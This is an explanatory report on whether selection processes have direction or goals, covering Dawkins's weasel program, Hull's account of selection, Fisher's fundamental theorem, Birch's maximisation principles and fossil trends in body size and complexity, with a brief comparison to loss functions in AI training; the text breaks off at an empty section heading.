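# Direction and external goals in selection processes: evolution, science and the training of AI systems

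## What do selection, direction and goal mean?

In a selection process, some variants spread and others die out because of how they fare in their environment. The best-known example is natural selection, Charles Darwin's explanation of how species change. Scholars have since described other processes in the same terms, including the immune system's response to infection, the growth of scientific knowledge and, more loosely, the training of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Such a process can improve things step by step without a designer, whether or not the steps lead anywhere in particular. The philosopher David Hull (1988), in *A Mechanism and Its Metaphysics*, held that evolution and science both work by selection but differ in whether they lead somewhere in particular, because the laws of nature scientists seek stay the same while the environments of organisms keep changing. Judging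 this claim requires knowing what it would mean for a selection process to have a direction or a goal, which a toy example can help explain.

### The weasel program

In *The Blind Watchmaker*, the biologist Richard Dawkins (1986) describes a short computer program he wrote whose target is a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. The program starts with 28 random characters, each a capital letter or a space. It copies this string many times with occasional errors, compares every copy with the target, keeps the one that matches best, however slightly, and makes the next batch of copies from it. The first run had reached METHINGS IT ISWLIKE B WECSEL by generation 30, and it reached the target in generation 43. Two more runs took 64 and 41 generations. There are 27^28 strings of this length, about 1.2 × 10^40, and Dawkins estimated that the same computer would have needed around 10^30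 years to find the target if it had typed a fresh random string at every try.

The weasel program is faster than random typing because it keeps a partly correct string and builds on it, while random typing discards it. A correct letter, once found, mostly stays, since a copy that loses it through an error is usually beaten by a sibling that still has it. Dawkins calls this cumulative selection, and contrasts it with single-step selection, in which every try starts afresh. Cumulative selection depends on partial credit. If the program had rewarded only the complete sentence, all wrong strings would have scored the same, and breeding from them would have been about as hopeless as random typing.

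Dawkins warned that the program is a misleading picture of life, because it compares every generation with a sentence that somebody chose beforehand and nature has no equivalent of that sentence. "Evolution has no long-term goal," he wrote. Natural selection always works on a short-term criterion, which is survival or, more generally, reproductive success. Any apparent progress towards a distant end is a by-product of many generations of such selection.

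### A target that moves

A small change would make the program more like biological evolution. If a new random string of 28 characters replaced the target every fifty generations, a string that perfectly matched the old target would match the new one in about one place, no better than a random string. The match would then start to improve again. Within each stretch of fifty generations, the string would improve as steadily as in the original program, but over a thousand stretches it would make no lasting progress toward any one target.

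In a milder version, only three randomly chosen letters of the target change at a time. The string never falls far behind the target and looks well adapted at any moment, but it still wanders. After fifty such changes, almost every position has changed at least once, and the sentence about the weasel is gone.

Turney (1999), in *Increasing Evolvability Considered as a Large-Scale Trend in Evolution*, ran something close to the gentler version. The traits under selection were strings of 50 binary digits, and random mutation changed a tenth of the target's digits after every 8,000 births. Between changes, the population came to match the target more closely. Turney also observed that selection cannot keep up if the target changes too much. So even short-run improvement needs a standard that stays the same for a while. The *standard of selection* is whatever determines which variants spread.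 It is fixed if it stays the same throughout the process and moving if it changes.

*What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, an essay on programs that breed candidate solutions to a problem, discusses how little change a moving standard may produce over time. When the environment goes back and forth, evolution in the short run is as fast as the environmental changes it follows, but its long-run rate grows only with the square root of the rate of those changes. Similarly, someone who takes a hundred steps, each in a random direction, typically ends up about ten steps from the start.

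A long-run trend can occur even when the target keeps moving. In a second model, from Turney's *A Simple Model of Unbounded Evolutionary Versatility as a Largest-Scale Trend*, the strings can grow, each carries its own mutation rate, and a fifth of the target changes after every 100 births. Fitness drops at each change and then recovers, while the strings get longer. They were still lengthening when Turney stopped the runs after ten million births. When the target never changed, growth stopped after about 165,000 births on average, because mutation did more harm than good and selection drove the mutation rate to zero.

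Turney takes this to show that purely local selection can produce a global trend, and in his model it does. But the trend towards length follows the scoring rule, the part of the standard that stays fixed while the target's digits change. A string scores one point for each digit that matches the target and loses nothing for digits that do not, so an extra digit adds half a point on average, whatever the target is. When someone reports a long-run trend in a changing environment, it seems worth asking what in that environment stayed the same.

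### Adaptation, direction and two kinds of goal

People often run together four things that these programs pull apart.

- Local adaptation is improvement by the standard that holds here and now.
- Global direction is change that keeps approaching the same end, or keeps rising on the same measure, over the whole history of a process.
- An external goal is an end that someone or something sets in advance from outside the process and that serves to judge the variants.
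- A represented goal is an end that an agent itself holds and acts on.

When the target moves, the strings adapt locally but have no global direction. The same is true of the moth species Dawkins mentions, which turned dark in the hundred years or so after the industrial revolution. Dark moths are hard for birds to see on sooty bark, but once the air clears and the bark turns pale, light moths regain the advantage. Each change is an improvement when it happens, but together they return the moths to their original colour.

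Global direction does not need an external goal. In a lake whose conditions never changed, the fish could keep approaching the form that does best there for as long as any improvement remained open to them, even though nobody had chosen that form. The lake is outside the fish and determines which of them survive, but this makes it a standard rather than a goal. Every selection process has a standard, since otherwise nothing would determine which variants spread. For there to be a goal, the end must also exist somewhere as an end before the process reaches it. In the weasel program it does, as a line of text in the code. In the lake, nothing is compared with anything. The genes of a surviving fish survive automatically because they are inside it, as Dawkins says of natural selection generally.

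An external goal does not always give a selection process global direction. Dawkins wrote another program that draws branching figures, which he called biomorphs, and shows a set of slightly different offspring on the screen. A person picks one to breed from. The person can select consistently for likeness to a weeping willow, for example, but in Dawkins's experience the selector more often chooses on a whim. The selector then applies an external goal at every step, but no single goal lasts long enough to give the process global direction.

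The things under selection also don't have to share the goal of whoever selects them. Dog breeders turned the wolf into the Pekinese and the Saint Bernard within a few thousand years at most, but no dog along the way was trying to become either breed. Even something that matches a goal exactly need not have that goal. In the weasel program, the final string is identical to the target but doesn't aim at it. If a copying error spoils a letter, the program restores it over the next few generations without the string doing anything.

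A process can also have a represented goal without having a global direction. Hull imagines scientists in a world where everything about nature changes haphazardly. They would want to find its laws as much as real scientists do, but they would revise their theories for ever. Hull writes that goal-directed behaviour has a global direction "only when the goal stays put".

### Hull's general definition

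So far this report has used "selection" loosely, for moths, dogs and strings of letters. Hull wanted a definition general enough to cover more than genes, but not so general that it included balls rolling down slopes and planets circling the sun. Biologists had long argued over whether the "unit of selection" is the gene or the organism. Hull thought the phrase was ambiguous, because selection involves two roles and different things can fill them.

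A replicator, in his terms, is "an entity that passes on its structure largely intact in successive replications". The copies must themselves be able to make copies, so a gene that produced only sterile copies would not qualify. An interactor is an entity that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, in a way that causes some replicators to leave more copies than others. Selection is the process in which interactors die out and multiply at different rates, causing the replicators that produced them to persist at different rates. A lineage is an entity that lasts indefinitely through replication, whether or not it changes.

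In the biomorph program, nine numbers serve as the genes of each figure. Only these numbers pass from parent to offspring, so they are the replicators. The person at the screen chooses by the figure's shape and never looks at the numbers, so the figure is the interactor. In the weasel program, a single string is both replicator and interactor. Hull supposes that one entity also filled both roles when life began, before there were organisms to serve as interactors for genes.

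Hull's definition counts a change in how common replicators are as selection only if interaction with the environment caused it. This excludes drift, in which replicators become more or less common by luck. Dawkins describes the solar system as a kind of sieve, because a planet that moved at the wrong speed would not have stayed in its orbit, and he calls this sieving single-step selection. Hull's definition excludes it because planets do not make copies of themselves. Hull and Dawkins use the word "selection" differently, but both think that the interesting results require copying.

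Hull names three processes that meet the definition. In biological evolution, genes are the main replicators and organisms are the standard example of interactors, although interactors can also exist at other levels. In certain wasps, several queens share a young hive until all but one are dead, and from then on the whole hive is the interactor. The immune response takes place within the life of one organism. The body makes a great many kinds of immune cells, those that happen to bind the invader multiply, and the organism's offspring do not genetically inherit the result. In conceptual change, the replicators are ideas, including problems, proposed solutions, methods, reports of data and even beliefs about what science is for. They spread through books, journals, computers and brains. Scientists are the main interactors because they test these ideas against the world.

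The list is open to revision. In *A general account of selection*, Hull, Langman and Glenn (2001) grouped operant learning with genes and the immune system. In operant learning, the consequences of a behaviour make an animal more or less likely to repeat it. They conceded that it is difficult to give an account that covers all three without becoming so broad that it is empty.

Hull's definition does not mention improvement, direction or a goal. It does not mention intention either, so Hull accepts that a breeder's choices and natural selection are fundamentally the same sort of process. Whether a selection process has a direction must therefore depend on something further, and the obvious candidate is the standard.

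### Fitness and loss

In biology the standard is called fitness, the expected reproductive success of a type in a given environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Evolutionary Epistemology* explains that a type becomes more common exactly when its fitness is above the current average of the population. If half of a population leaves three offspring each and the other half two, the offspring of the more fertile half make up 60 per cent of the next generation. In another environment, the numbers for the same two types may be reversed.

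In the training of AI systems, the corresponding role belongs to the loss function, a formula that scores a model's errors, with lower scores being better. Gradient descent trains a model by repeatedly making small changes to its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. This fits Hull's scheme badly, because gradient descent ordinarily adjusts one model and involves no population of rivals in which some leave copies and others die out. But the loss function is still a standard that determines which changes the model undergoes, so one can ask the same questions about it as about fitness.

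Three questions apply to life, science and AI training: is the standard of selection fixed, who or what sets it, and does the thing under selection come to hold it as its own goal? In the original weasel program, the standard is fixed, Dawkins set it, and the strings hold no goals. These questions are harder to answer for the real cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension between the usual picture of science as converging on the truth and the usual picture of biological evolution as producing diversity and making progress at most locally. Anyone who explains science by selection has to say where the convergence comes from. In AI training, people write the loss function beforehand, much as Dawkins typed in his sentence. But a trained model can do far more than a string of 28 characters, and whether it comes to pursue what the loss function rewards is a serious question.

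## Does natural selection maximise anything?

Charles Darwin denied that natural selection must lead to progress. In later editions of *On the Origin of Species* he explained that it only preserves variations that are useful to a creature in its conditions of life, so a successful simple organism may stay simple indefinitely. But many biologists since have thought that selection always increases something, most obviously fitness. If they are right, evolution has a kind of global direction, however much the environment changes. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch quotes ecology textbooks that take it for granted that selection maximises fitness. He adds that most population geneticists, who study how genes become more or less common, doubt that anyone can justify this claim.

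### Wright's landscape

Most talk of selection "climbing" draws on the adaptive landscape, which the geneticist Sewall Wright proposed in 1932. In its usual version, each point on a map represents a possible population, described by how common each allele (gene variant) is, and the height at that point is the population's mean fitness. Selection moves a population uphill until it reaches a peak, where any further change in allele frequencies would lower mean fitness.

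The peak may not be the highest one, and selection alone cannot take a population down through a valley to reach a higher one. Wright thought that drift could do this in small, partly isolated populations. *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (Frank, 2011) describes his long quarrel over this with the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher. Fisher answered that selection fluctuates from year to year and shifts allele frequencies in large populations too, so small, isolated ones have no special importance.

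It is also not always clear what the map represents. Pigliucci points out in *Landscapes, Surfaces, and Morphospaces* that Wright's original paper contains several diagrams that cannot all refer to the same thing. In some versions, a point is one individual's combination of genes, and the height is that individual's fitness. A peak for individuals need not be a peak for populations, because a population may be unable to consist only of its fittest type.

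Fisher had a more basic objection, which Frank and Slatkin (1992) recount in *Fisher's Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*. Wright had shown that under some conditions the rate at which an allele spreads depends on the slope of mean fitness. Fisher did not dispute the mathematics, but he complained that it made selection look as if it were governed by the average condition of the species. Selection acts on individuals, so an allele spreads if its bearers have more offspring than others, even if this leaves the population worse off.

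### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

To see what selection does to an average, it helps to have an exact way of keeping the books. George Price supplied one in the early 1970s:

Δz̄ = [Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)] / w̄

Here z is any measurable trait, z̄ is its mean in the population, and Δz̄ is the change in that mean from one generation to the next. An individual has w offspring, and w̄ is the mean of w. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. Δz is the difference between a parent's value and the average value of its offspring, and E(w Δz) is the average of w times that difference over all parents.

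The covariance term measures the effect of some individuals reproducing more than others. The other term covers whatever makes offspring differ from their parents. The equation only splits the change in a trait's average into these two parts, so it holds for any trait and implies nothing about which way the trait will change.

Fisher had claimed something stronger in 1930. His "fundamental theorem of natural selection" equates the rate of increase in fitness with the genetic variance in fitness, and he compared it to the second law of thermodynamics. For separate generations, Grafen (2018), in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, writes it as:

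Δ_NS w̄ = V_A / w̄

V_A, the additive genetic variance in fitness, is the variance of individuals' predicted fitnesses. Each prediction is the sum of fixed scores assigned to the individual's alleles, and the scores are chosen to make the predictions as accurate as possible. A variance cannot be negative, so for forty years nearly everyone took Fisher to be claiming that mean fitness never falls. Since geneticists could construct cases in which it does fall, they concluded that his theorem held only under special conditions.

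Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, showed that earlier readers had misread the left-hand side of Fisher's theorem. Δ_NS w̄, where NS stands for natural selection, is only part of the change in mean fitness. It is the change that would occur if allele frequencies shifted as they do but every allele kept its present score. Fisher attributed the rest to the "environment", which included the weather, other species, crowding and even changes in how common the other genes were. The geneticist Warren Ewens brought this reading to his colleagues' attention in 1989, and it is now the accepted one.

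Read this way, the theorem is true with almost no special assumptions, but it no longer guarantees improvement over time. Selection always makes a species better suited to the conditions of an instant ago, but, as Price put it, "the standard of 'fitness' changes from instant to instant", so mean fitness is about as likely to fall as to rise. He found this disappointing and thought a theorem about increase by some fixed standard would be much more interesting.

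### Cooperators and defectors

Selection can favour the fitter type in every generation while the population gets steadily less fit. Suppose, for example, that a large population consists of cooperators, who help others but have fewer offspring as a result, and defectors, who accept help and give none. Offspring are of the same type as their parent. If p is the proportion of cooperators, a cooperator has 1 + 3p offspring on average and a defector has 2 + 3p. Both types have 3p more offspring because of the help they receive, but cooperators have 1 fewer because of the help they give.

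When p is 0.9, cooperators have 3.7 offspring and defectors 4.7, and the mean is 3.80. In the next generation the proportion of cooperators is 0.9 × 3.7 / 3.8, or about 0.876. Mean fitness works out at 2 + 2p, so it is now about 3.753. It has fallen by 0.047, and the fall has two parts:

- About 2.4 per cent of the population has moved from the less fit type to the type that is fitter by 1. If nothing else had changed, this would have raised mean fitness by 0.024.
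- There are now fewer cooperators, so everyone gets less help. This lowers everybody's fitness by 3 × 0.0237, or 0.071.

The gain of 0.024 matches Fisher's theorem, which gives the gain as the variance in fitness (0.9 × 0.1 × 1² = 0.09) divided by mean fitness (3.80). The Price equation gives the same split if the trait z is fitness itself, because the covariance of fitness with itself is its variance. The remaining term is the loss of 0.071 between parents and offspring.

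After ten generations, about 35 per cent of the population cooperates and mean fitness has fallen to about 2.70. It keeps falling until it reaches 2, when no cooperators are left. Because mean fitness is 2 + 2p, the ground on Wright's map rises towards cooperation everywhere, yet selection takes the population downhill the whole way.

Selection is frequency-dependent when the fitness of a type depends on how common the types are. Birch summarises more than fifty years of work on this kind of selection: mean fitness does not reliably increase, and it is rarely at a maximum when the population settles. In some models the population settles stably at a minimum of fitness, where it may split into two diverging groups.

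Mean fitness can also fall without frequency dependence. The standard example is a 1964 model by Patrick Moran in which two genes jointly affect fitness. Sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of alleles, so an allele that benefited a parent may harm offspring that carry it alongside different alleles.

### Does selection cause the fall?

One could reply that selection added 0.024 in the example and the environment then counteracted this gain. Grafen defends Fisher's division along these lines. He leaves out the later change in everyone's fitness because, he argues, natural selection has no foresight. It acts on the differences in reproduction that exist now, so their effects on next year's conditions should not count in measuring it.

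His simulations, which rework examples by Ewens and Sabin Lessard, show why one might want such a measure. A gene has two alleles, and its three genotypes have fitnesses of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 and start at frequencies of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. In one generation, mean fitness rises by 0.0074 with random mating and by 0.0220 with self-fertilisation. The same parents have the same numbers of offspring in both cases, so selection cannot have differed. Fisher's quantity is 0.0114 both times, and the remaining change comes from how mating sorts alleles into genotypes. In another run, Grafen holds population size constant, which fixes mean fitness at 1. The alleles spread just as before, so a flat mean fitness does not show that adaptation has stopped.

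Birch thinks that Fisher's quantity still cannot be the change that selection causes, because selection often changes the effects that alleles have on fitness by changing their frequencies, and Fisher's quantity leaves this out. I think most readers will agree that the example of the cooperators supports him. Nothing except selection happened to that population, so selection caused both the gain of 0.024 and the loss of 0.071. In a shorter chapter, *Fitness maximization*, Birch describes selection as pushing the population uphill while also reshaping the landscape.

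Ewens also rejects the causal reading. He suggests that Fisher's quantity is the part of the change one can calculate without knowing who mates with whom. Everyone in this dispute accepts the numbers. Grafen's measure looks useful for separating selection from other evolutionary processes, but it is little help in finding a global direction, because it measures each generation's gain by that generation's own standard.

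### Running to stay in place

Fisher himself did not expect mean fitness to keep rising. If fitness is a population's growth rate, it has to stay close to zero over the long run, or the species would die out or overrun the earth. He wrote the total change in mean fitness as W − D − M/C, where W is the additive genetic variance, D is the rate at which the environment gets worse, M is mean fitness and C is a constant. The term M/C represents the effect of crowding.

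*A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (Grafen, 2020) models a trait whose best value moves at a constant speed. The population ends up following the optimum at a fixed distance, λτ/μ, where λ is the speed of the optimum, τ is larger when selection is weaker, and μ² is the rate at which mutation supplies new variation. From then on, selection raises mean fitness at a constant rate, and the movement of the optimum lowers it at exactly the same rate. The model also led Grafen to qualify Fisher's claim, because selection against extreme trait values raises fitness in a way that the theorem does not count.

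The environment that gets worse may consist of other members of the same species. In many bird populations, larger clutches seem to bring higher fitness and differences in clutch size are partly genetic, yet clutches do not get larger. Frank and Slatkin discuss a model by Cooke and colleagues that explains how this can happen. The number of eggs depends on the size of a bird's territory, which depends on how aggressive the bird is compared with the average. More aggressive birds get more land and leave more young, so aggression increases. But land is limited, and once all the birds are more aggressive, the average territory is the same size as before.

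The biologist Leigh Van Valen named this sort of race in 1973 after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that she has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. In the Red Queen hypothesis the competitors are mainly other species. Predators and prey may both get faster, for example, without either gaining on the other. Such a race can have a direction in a trait such as speed or aggression but none in fitness. Finding out whether such trends last requires looking at the fossil record.

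Sometimes not even the trait keeps evolving in one direction. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported in 1996 that the mating strategies of male side-blotched lizards in California work like rock-paper-scissors. Orange-throated males are aggressive and take territory from blue-throated males. Yellow-throated males sneak matings on orange males' large territories, but blue males guard their mates closely enough to keep yellow males out. Each type does well when the type it beats is common, and over six years the three types rose and fell in frequency in turn.

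Where selection produces true cycles, it cannot always raise mean fitness or any other quantity, however complicated, that depends only on the mix of types in the population. A population that completes a cycle returns to its original mix, so the quantity must return to its original value, which would be impossible if it had risen at every step.

### Four things "maximise" could mean

So far the quantity to be maximised has been the mean fitness of a population. Behavioural ecologists usually focus on the individual instead, treating an animal as if it were choosing the feasible strategy that is best for its own fitness. Birch also separates claims about a population's equilibrium from claims about its direction of change, and combining the two distinctions gives four principles.

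The cooperators are a counterexample to half of them, and the allele for sickle-cell anaemia is a counterexample to the rest. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of this allele resist the disease, while people with two copies have severe anaemia. Suppose, for illustration, that fitness is 0.9 with no copies, 1 with one copy and 0.2 with two, and that people mate at random. If the allele starts out as half of all copies of the gene, half the people have a single copy and mean fitness is 0.775. Selection then makes the allele rarer until it accounts for one in nine copies of the gene. Mean fitness is now 0.911, the highest possible at any frequency of the allele, but only about a fifth of the people have the best phenotype (the characteristics an organism actually has), down from half.

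| Birch's principle | Cooperators and defectors | Sickle-cell allele |
|---|---|---|
| MAX-A: a population is at a stable equilibrium exactly when its mean fitness is at a maximum | Fails: it settles where mean fitness is lowest | Holds: it settles at 0.911 |
| MAX-B: selection reliably moves a population towards higher mean fitness | Fails: mean fitness falls from 3.80 to 2 | Holds: mean fitness rises from 0.775 to 0.911 |
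| MAX-C: a population is at a stable equilibrium exactly when every organism has the phenotype that is best for it | Holds: defecting is best for each individual | Fails: about four in five people lack the best phenotype |
| MAX-D: selection reliably moves a population towards the point where every organism has the phenotype that is best for it | Holds: defectors take over | Fails: people with the best phenotype become rarer |

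In the sickle-cell case, the best phenotype does not breed true. If both parents have one copy of the gene, on average a quarter of their children will have two copies and a quarter will have none. This obstacle might be only temporary. Peter Hammerstein compares an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several stops before its final one. Where it stops along the way depends on genetic details, and at any of these earlier stops a new mutation may get round the obstacle. At the final stop, every organism is doing the best it can given what the others do, which economists call a Nash equilibrium.

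Hammerstein's streetcar theory supports the idea that organisms end up with the best feasible phenotype, but only if evolution has enough time to reach it. Birch stresses that the environment must favour the same phenotype for long enough, and that the genetics must be flexible enough to let the right mutations spread. Biologists cannot prove in general that these conditions are met, so they have to study the history of each trait.

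### The case for maximisation

Grafen has made the most sustained attempt to prove a general result. His Formal Darwinism project aims to justify treating an organism as if it were trying to maximise its fitness. The project does not require mean fitness to rise, so the decline of the cooperators does not count against it. Grafen starts with the Price equation and an optimisation programme, which consists of a set of feasible phenotypes and a quantity to maximise. He then proves conditional statements, or "links", that connect the two. One link is that if individuals attain different amounts of the quantity, the change in each gene's frequency equals the gene's covariance with those amounts.

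Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, sympathise with Grafen's project but doubt that it gives ecologists what they need. Someone who expects animals to be well designed is assuming that good designs were among the available variants and that genetics did not stop the best one from taking over. Grafen's links depend on neither assumption, since they hold however narrow the set of feasible phenotypes is, and even in cases like sickle-cell, where the best phenotype never takes over. The links would therefore hold in a world full of badly designed organisms, so they cannot rule out that ours is such a world.

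An earlier, stronger version of the link about unequal individuals added that there is scope for selection as long as some individuals do worse than others. This looks false for sickle-cell, where people differ in fitness but the allele frequencies have stopped changing. Grafen defends it by counting genes that could conceivably exist as well as those that do. Okasha and Paternotte call this "rather devious", but they also think the links could be valuable as conditions that any definition of fitness should meet.

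Grafen answers that the sickle-cell cases are exceptional, and he may well be right. Ecologists who assume that animals maximise their fitness have had a good deal of success, which would be surprising if genetic obstacles were everywhere. But then, as Okasha and Paternotte say, this success, rather than the theorems, justifies the assumption.

In *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem*, a chapter of his 2018 book on agents and goals in evolution, Samir Okasha concludes that selection optimises only in a weak sense. Populations climb the adaptive landscape only under particular conditions, and even then they do not usually take the steepest route, whereas gradient descent does so by design. He therefore thinks it misleading to liken selection to an agent choosing means to a goal. Birch is similarly sceptical of universal principles of maximisation. He suggests that biologists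 look for principles that hold under certain conditions, and then show that those conditions held for particular traits.

### When selection climbs

The least controversial case of maximisation is a population of asexual organisms that differ in one gene and whose fitnesses stay the same whatever the others do. If one strain of bacteria always divides faster than another, it takes over, and the mean rate of division rises until it equals that of the faster strain. With sexual reproduction, mean fitness still rises reliably if only one gene affects fitness, mating is random, the genotypes differ only in survival and their fitnesses do not depend on how common they are. Birch warns that the result does not hold in general if any of these conditions fails. In both cases, the spread of an allele does not upset the effects on fitness that made it spread.

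Over long periods, Hammerstein's two conditions for maximisation apply to the design of individual organisms. The standard of selection must last, and the genetic system must be able to overcome its own constraints. A trait whose value depends mostly on physics, such as the shape of a swimming fish, is a good candidate because the water does not change as the fish evolve. A bird's aggression in defending its territory is a poor candidate because its value depends on how aggressive the neighbours are.

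## Does the history of life have an overall direction?

For most of its history, life on Earth consisted of single cells. It now includes blue whales, redwoods and ant colonies with millions of members. Selection need not raise a population's mean fitness, but life could still have an overall direction in some other quantity, and the usual candidates are body size and complexity. Biologists also argue about whether evolution would produce similar organisms if it started again. A long trend or a repeated outcome does not by itself show that evolution is heading for something, because both can come about in other ways.

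### Passive and driven trends

The palaeobiologist Daniel McShea distinguished two kinds of large-scale trend in 1994. In a driven trend, most lineages in a group tend to change in the same direction. In a passive trend, the lineages have no common tendency, but the average still moves, usually because there is a limit to how far they can change in one direction.

Stephen Jay Gould, a palaeontologist who distrusted talk of evolutionary progress, made the limit famous in his 1996 book *Full House*, where he compared life to a drunk staggering at random between a wall and a gutter. The drunk always ends up in the gutter because he can't go through the wall. Life likewise began about as small and simple as it could be, so it could spread only towards the larger and more complex.

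Suppose a lineage starts at the smallest possible size. At each step its size goes up or down by one unit with equal probability, except that at the minimum it can only go up. After n steps it is on average about √(2n/π) units above the minimum, which is 8 units after 100 steps and 16 after 400. The largest of a thousand such lineages would be roughly 34 units above the minimum after 100 steps and 69 after 400, but the most common size is 2 units above it in both cases. Gould thought life looks much like this, with bacteria still the most common kind of organism and a lengthening tail of bigger and more complicated ones.

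Without the limit, the average would not move, because as many lineages would shrink as grow. *Evolutionary Trends*, a review article, points out that the average can rise this way even if large size has no advantage. The average in the example keeps rising, so it has a global direction, but the limit is the only thing that stays the same throughout.

A real upward bias soon has a larger effect than the wall. If each step had a 55 per cent chance of going up, the bias alone would add about 10 units in 100 steps and 40 in 400.

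The distinction also affects what to expect next, as in McShea's example of intelligence in primates. If most primate lineages tend to become more intelligent, one can expect the same of ours. But if intelligence has merely spread out from a low starting point, a species far from the lower limit is as likely to lose intelligence as to gain it.

### Three tests

Biologists have several ways to tell passive trends from driven ones.

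- They check whether the minimum rises. If most lineages are growing, the smallest species should usually get bigger too. In a passive trend some species stay near the limit.
- They compare ancestors with their descendants and count increases and decreases. The ancestors must not be close to the limit, because *Evolutionary Trends* notes that descendants of a very simple species will probably be more complex than it is in either kind of trend.
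- They look at subgroups far from the limit. A wall gives the whole group a long tail on one side, but a subgroup that never comes near the wall should be roughly symmetrical. If the subgroup has the same long tail, something is probably pushing its members as well.

No single test is conclusive, partly because the answer can depend on the scale. *Evolutionary Trends* illustrates a case in which size or complexity has a driven trend within each lineage, but the trend is upward in some lineages and downward in others, so the trend for the whole group is passive.

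Passive and driven trends also don't correspond exactly to chance and selection. Selection can produce a passive trend by removing organisms too simple to survive, which maintains the lower limit on complexity. And a trend can be driven without selection if mutations in one direction are more common.

### Body size

Cope's rule, named after the nineteenth-century palaeontologist Edward Cope, is the generalisation that animal lineages tend to get larger over time. Horses were long the textbook example. But the fossil horses that Bruce MacFadden studied weighed between about 10 and 50 kilograms for the first 35 million years of their history. Over the next 20 million years, some lineages grew, some stayed about the same size and some shrank. The horses alive today happen to come from a lineage that grew. Gould remarked that the trend would hardly be apparent if the dwarf horse *Nannippus* had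 been the sole survivor.

In the most comprehensive test, *Cope's rule in the evolution of marine animals* (2015), Noel Heim, Jonathan Payne and their colleagues compiled the body sizes of 17,208 marine genera (groups of closely related species) from the past 542 million years. Mean body volume increased 150-fold, which is about a fivefold increase in length. Maximum volume increased more than 100,000-fold, while the minimum fell by less than a factor of ten.

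Since the minimum did not rise, the trend looks passive by the simplest test. But when the team simulated sizes drifting at random from a small starting value, drift could not account for the growth in the mean and maximum. An earlier conference abstract from the same group, *A Driven Trend Toward Larger Size in the Evolution of Marine Animals* (2014), compared three models. In the first, descendants were equally likely to be larger or smaller than their ancestors, and sizes had no limit. The second added a lower limit. In the third, which fitted best, descendants were more likely to be larger.

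According to the 2015 paper, most of the increase in size came from classes of large animals branching into more genera than classes of small ones, rather than from animals in most lineages growing because being bigger was usually an advantage. Suppose there are 90 genera with a volume of 1 and 10 with a volume of 100. The mean is 10.9. If the large genera multiply until there are 90 of them too, the mean rises to 50.5, although no lineage has grown in size. In the Price equation, with genera in place of individuals, the whole change in this example comes from the covariance between size and number of descendants, and none comes from differences in size between ancestors and descendants.

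The team does not completely understand why the classes of large animals did better, according to Payne in Stanford News' *Animals tend to evolve toward larger sizes over time, Stanford study finds* (2015). The team suspects that large animals benefit from moving faster, burrowing better and catching larger prey. The conference abstract also suggested that rising oxygen levels in shallow seas had made large bodies possible. These explanations have different implications for the future, because an advantage in catching prey could last as long as there are predators, while a rise in oxygen permits growth only up to a new limit. Classes also differ in many ways besides size, so some other trait may explain why these classes succeeded.

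The evidence is mixed on land and in smaller groups. *Ecological determinants of Cope's rule and its inverse* lists studies that support the rule in dinosaurs, marine mammals and North American fossil mammals, and others that contradict it in island lizards, some freshwater fish and insects. *Turtle body size evolution is determined by lineage-specific specializations* finds no directional pattern in turtles and reports that such patterns seem to be rare among vertebrates, with mammals and the extinct flying pterosaurs as exceptions. *Episodic body size variations of early Paleozoic trilobites* links episodes of size change in trilobites, extinct relatives of insects and crabs, to the amount of oxygen in the sea.

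A trend within lineages can also lead to extinctions that reverse it. Blaire Van Valkenburgh and colleagues reported in 2004 that members of the dog family in North America tended to get larger, and that the larger species were then more likely to go extinct. This happened even though large size benefited individuals.

### Complexity

Complexity is harder to study than size because people mean different things by it. McShea (1996), in *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution*, counts only how many different types of parts or interactions a system has. A demolished car is as complex as a working one by this definition. McShea accepts this because biologists often do not know what function a part has, or whether it has one, and he wanted a measure they could apply without that knowledge.

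He separates four types of complexity:

- the number of different physical parts
- the number of different interactions among parts
- the number of levels at which parts sit inside larger parts, such as cells inside organs
- the number of levels of command in a process, as when one event in an embryo sets off several others

A human may be more complex than a trilobite in one of these types of complexity and less complex in another, so there may be no answer to which is more complex overall. For animals as a whole, McShea found good evidence of a trend in only one of the four types, and only in the early part of the last 540 million years or so. He found support for other trends only in a few groups of animals. He pointed out that lists of increases, such as the folding of vertebrate brains, are weak evidence because they leave out decreases, such as the loss of parts in many parasites.

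McShea also compared the backbones of ancestors and descendants separated by about 30 million years. According to Discover's *Onward and Upward?*, his sample covered squirrels, ruminants, camels, whales and pangolins. Most pairs showed no significant change in complexity, and decreases offset the few increases.

More recent work on backbones has found more of a pattern. *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity* (Jones, Angielczyk and Pierce, 2019) found that complexity in the mammalian line rose in steps. Pierce's lab reports that the big steps seem to coincide with increases in aerobic capacity, the ability to sustain vigorous activity. The first big step came in the cynodonts, the group from which mammals descend, and another came in a large group of placental mammals. A separate analysis in 2023 found strong evidence that, across mammals, lineages that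 were already complex tended to become more so.

McShea's five comparisons could still be right. A few large steps at particular times can leave most ancestor–descendant pairs unchanged, and can look like a steady trend if the fossils are far apart in time. But steps that follow changes in how animals live would suggest a response to new opportunities rather than a constant pressure towards complexity.

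Outside mammals, the direction can be reversed. In a small sample of trilobites, *Quantifying the configurational complexity of biological systems in multivariate 'complexity space'* found that older genera tended to have more segments, which differed more from one another and were arranged less regularly.

Some sort of increase in complexity seems hard to deny for life as a whole. *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* (January 2026) compares the shapes of organisms and supports a stepwise increase in overall geometric complexity. It also warns that selection is very difficult to separate from random processes without measurements of complexity in the fossil record. For example, if repeated parts such as a centipede's legs start out alike, random changes will tend to make them different, because there are many ways for them to differ and only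 one way for them to be the same. McShea has argued that this gives organisms a built-in tendency to become more complex. If he is right, there could be a driven trend towards complexity even if selection never favoured it.

### The major transitions

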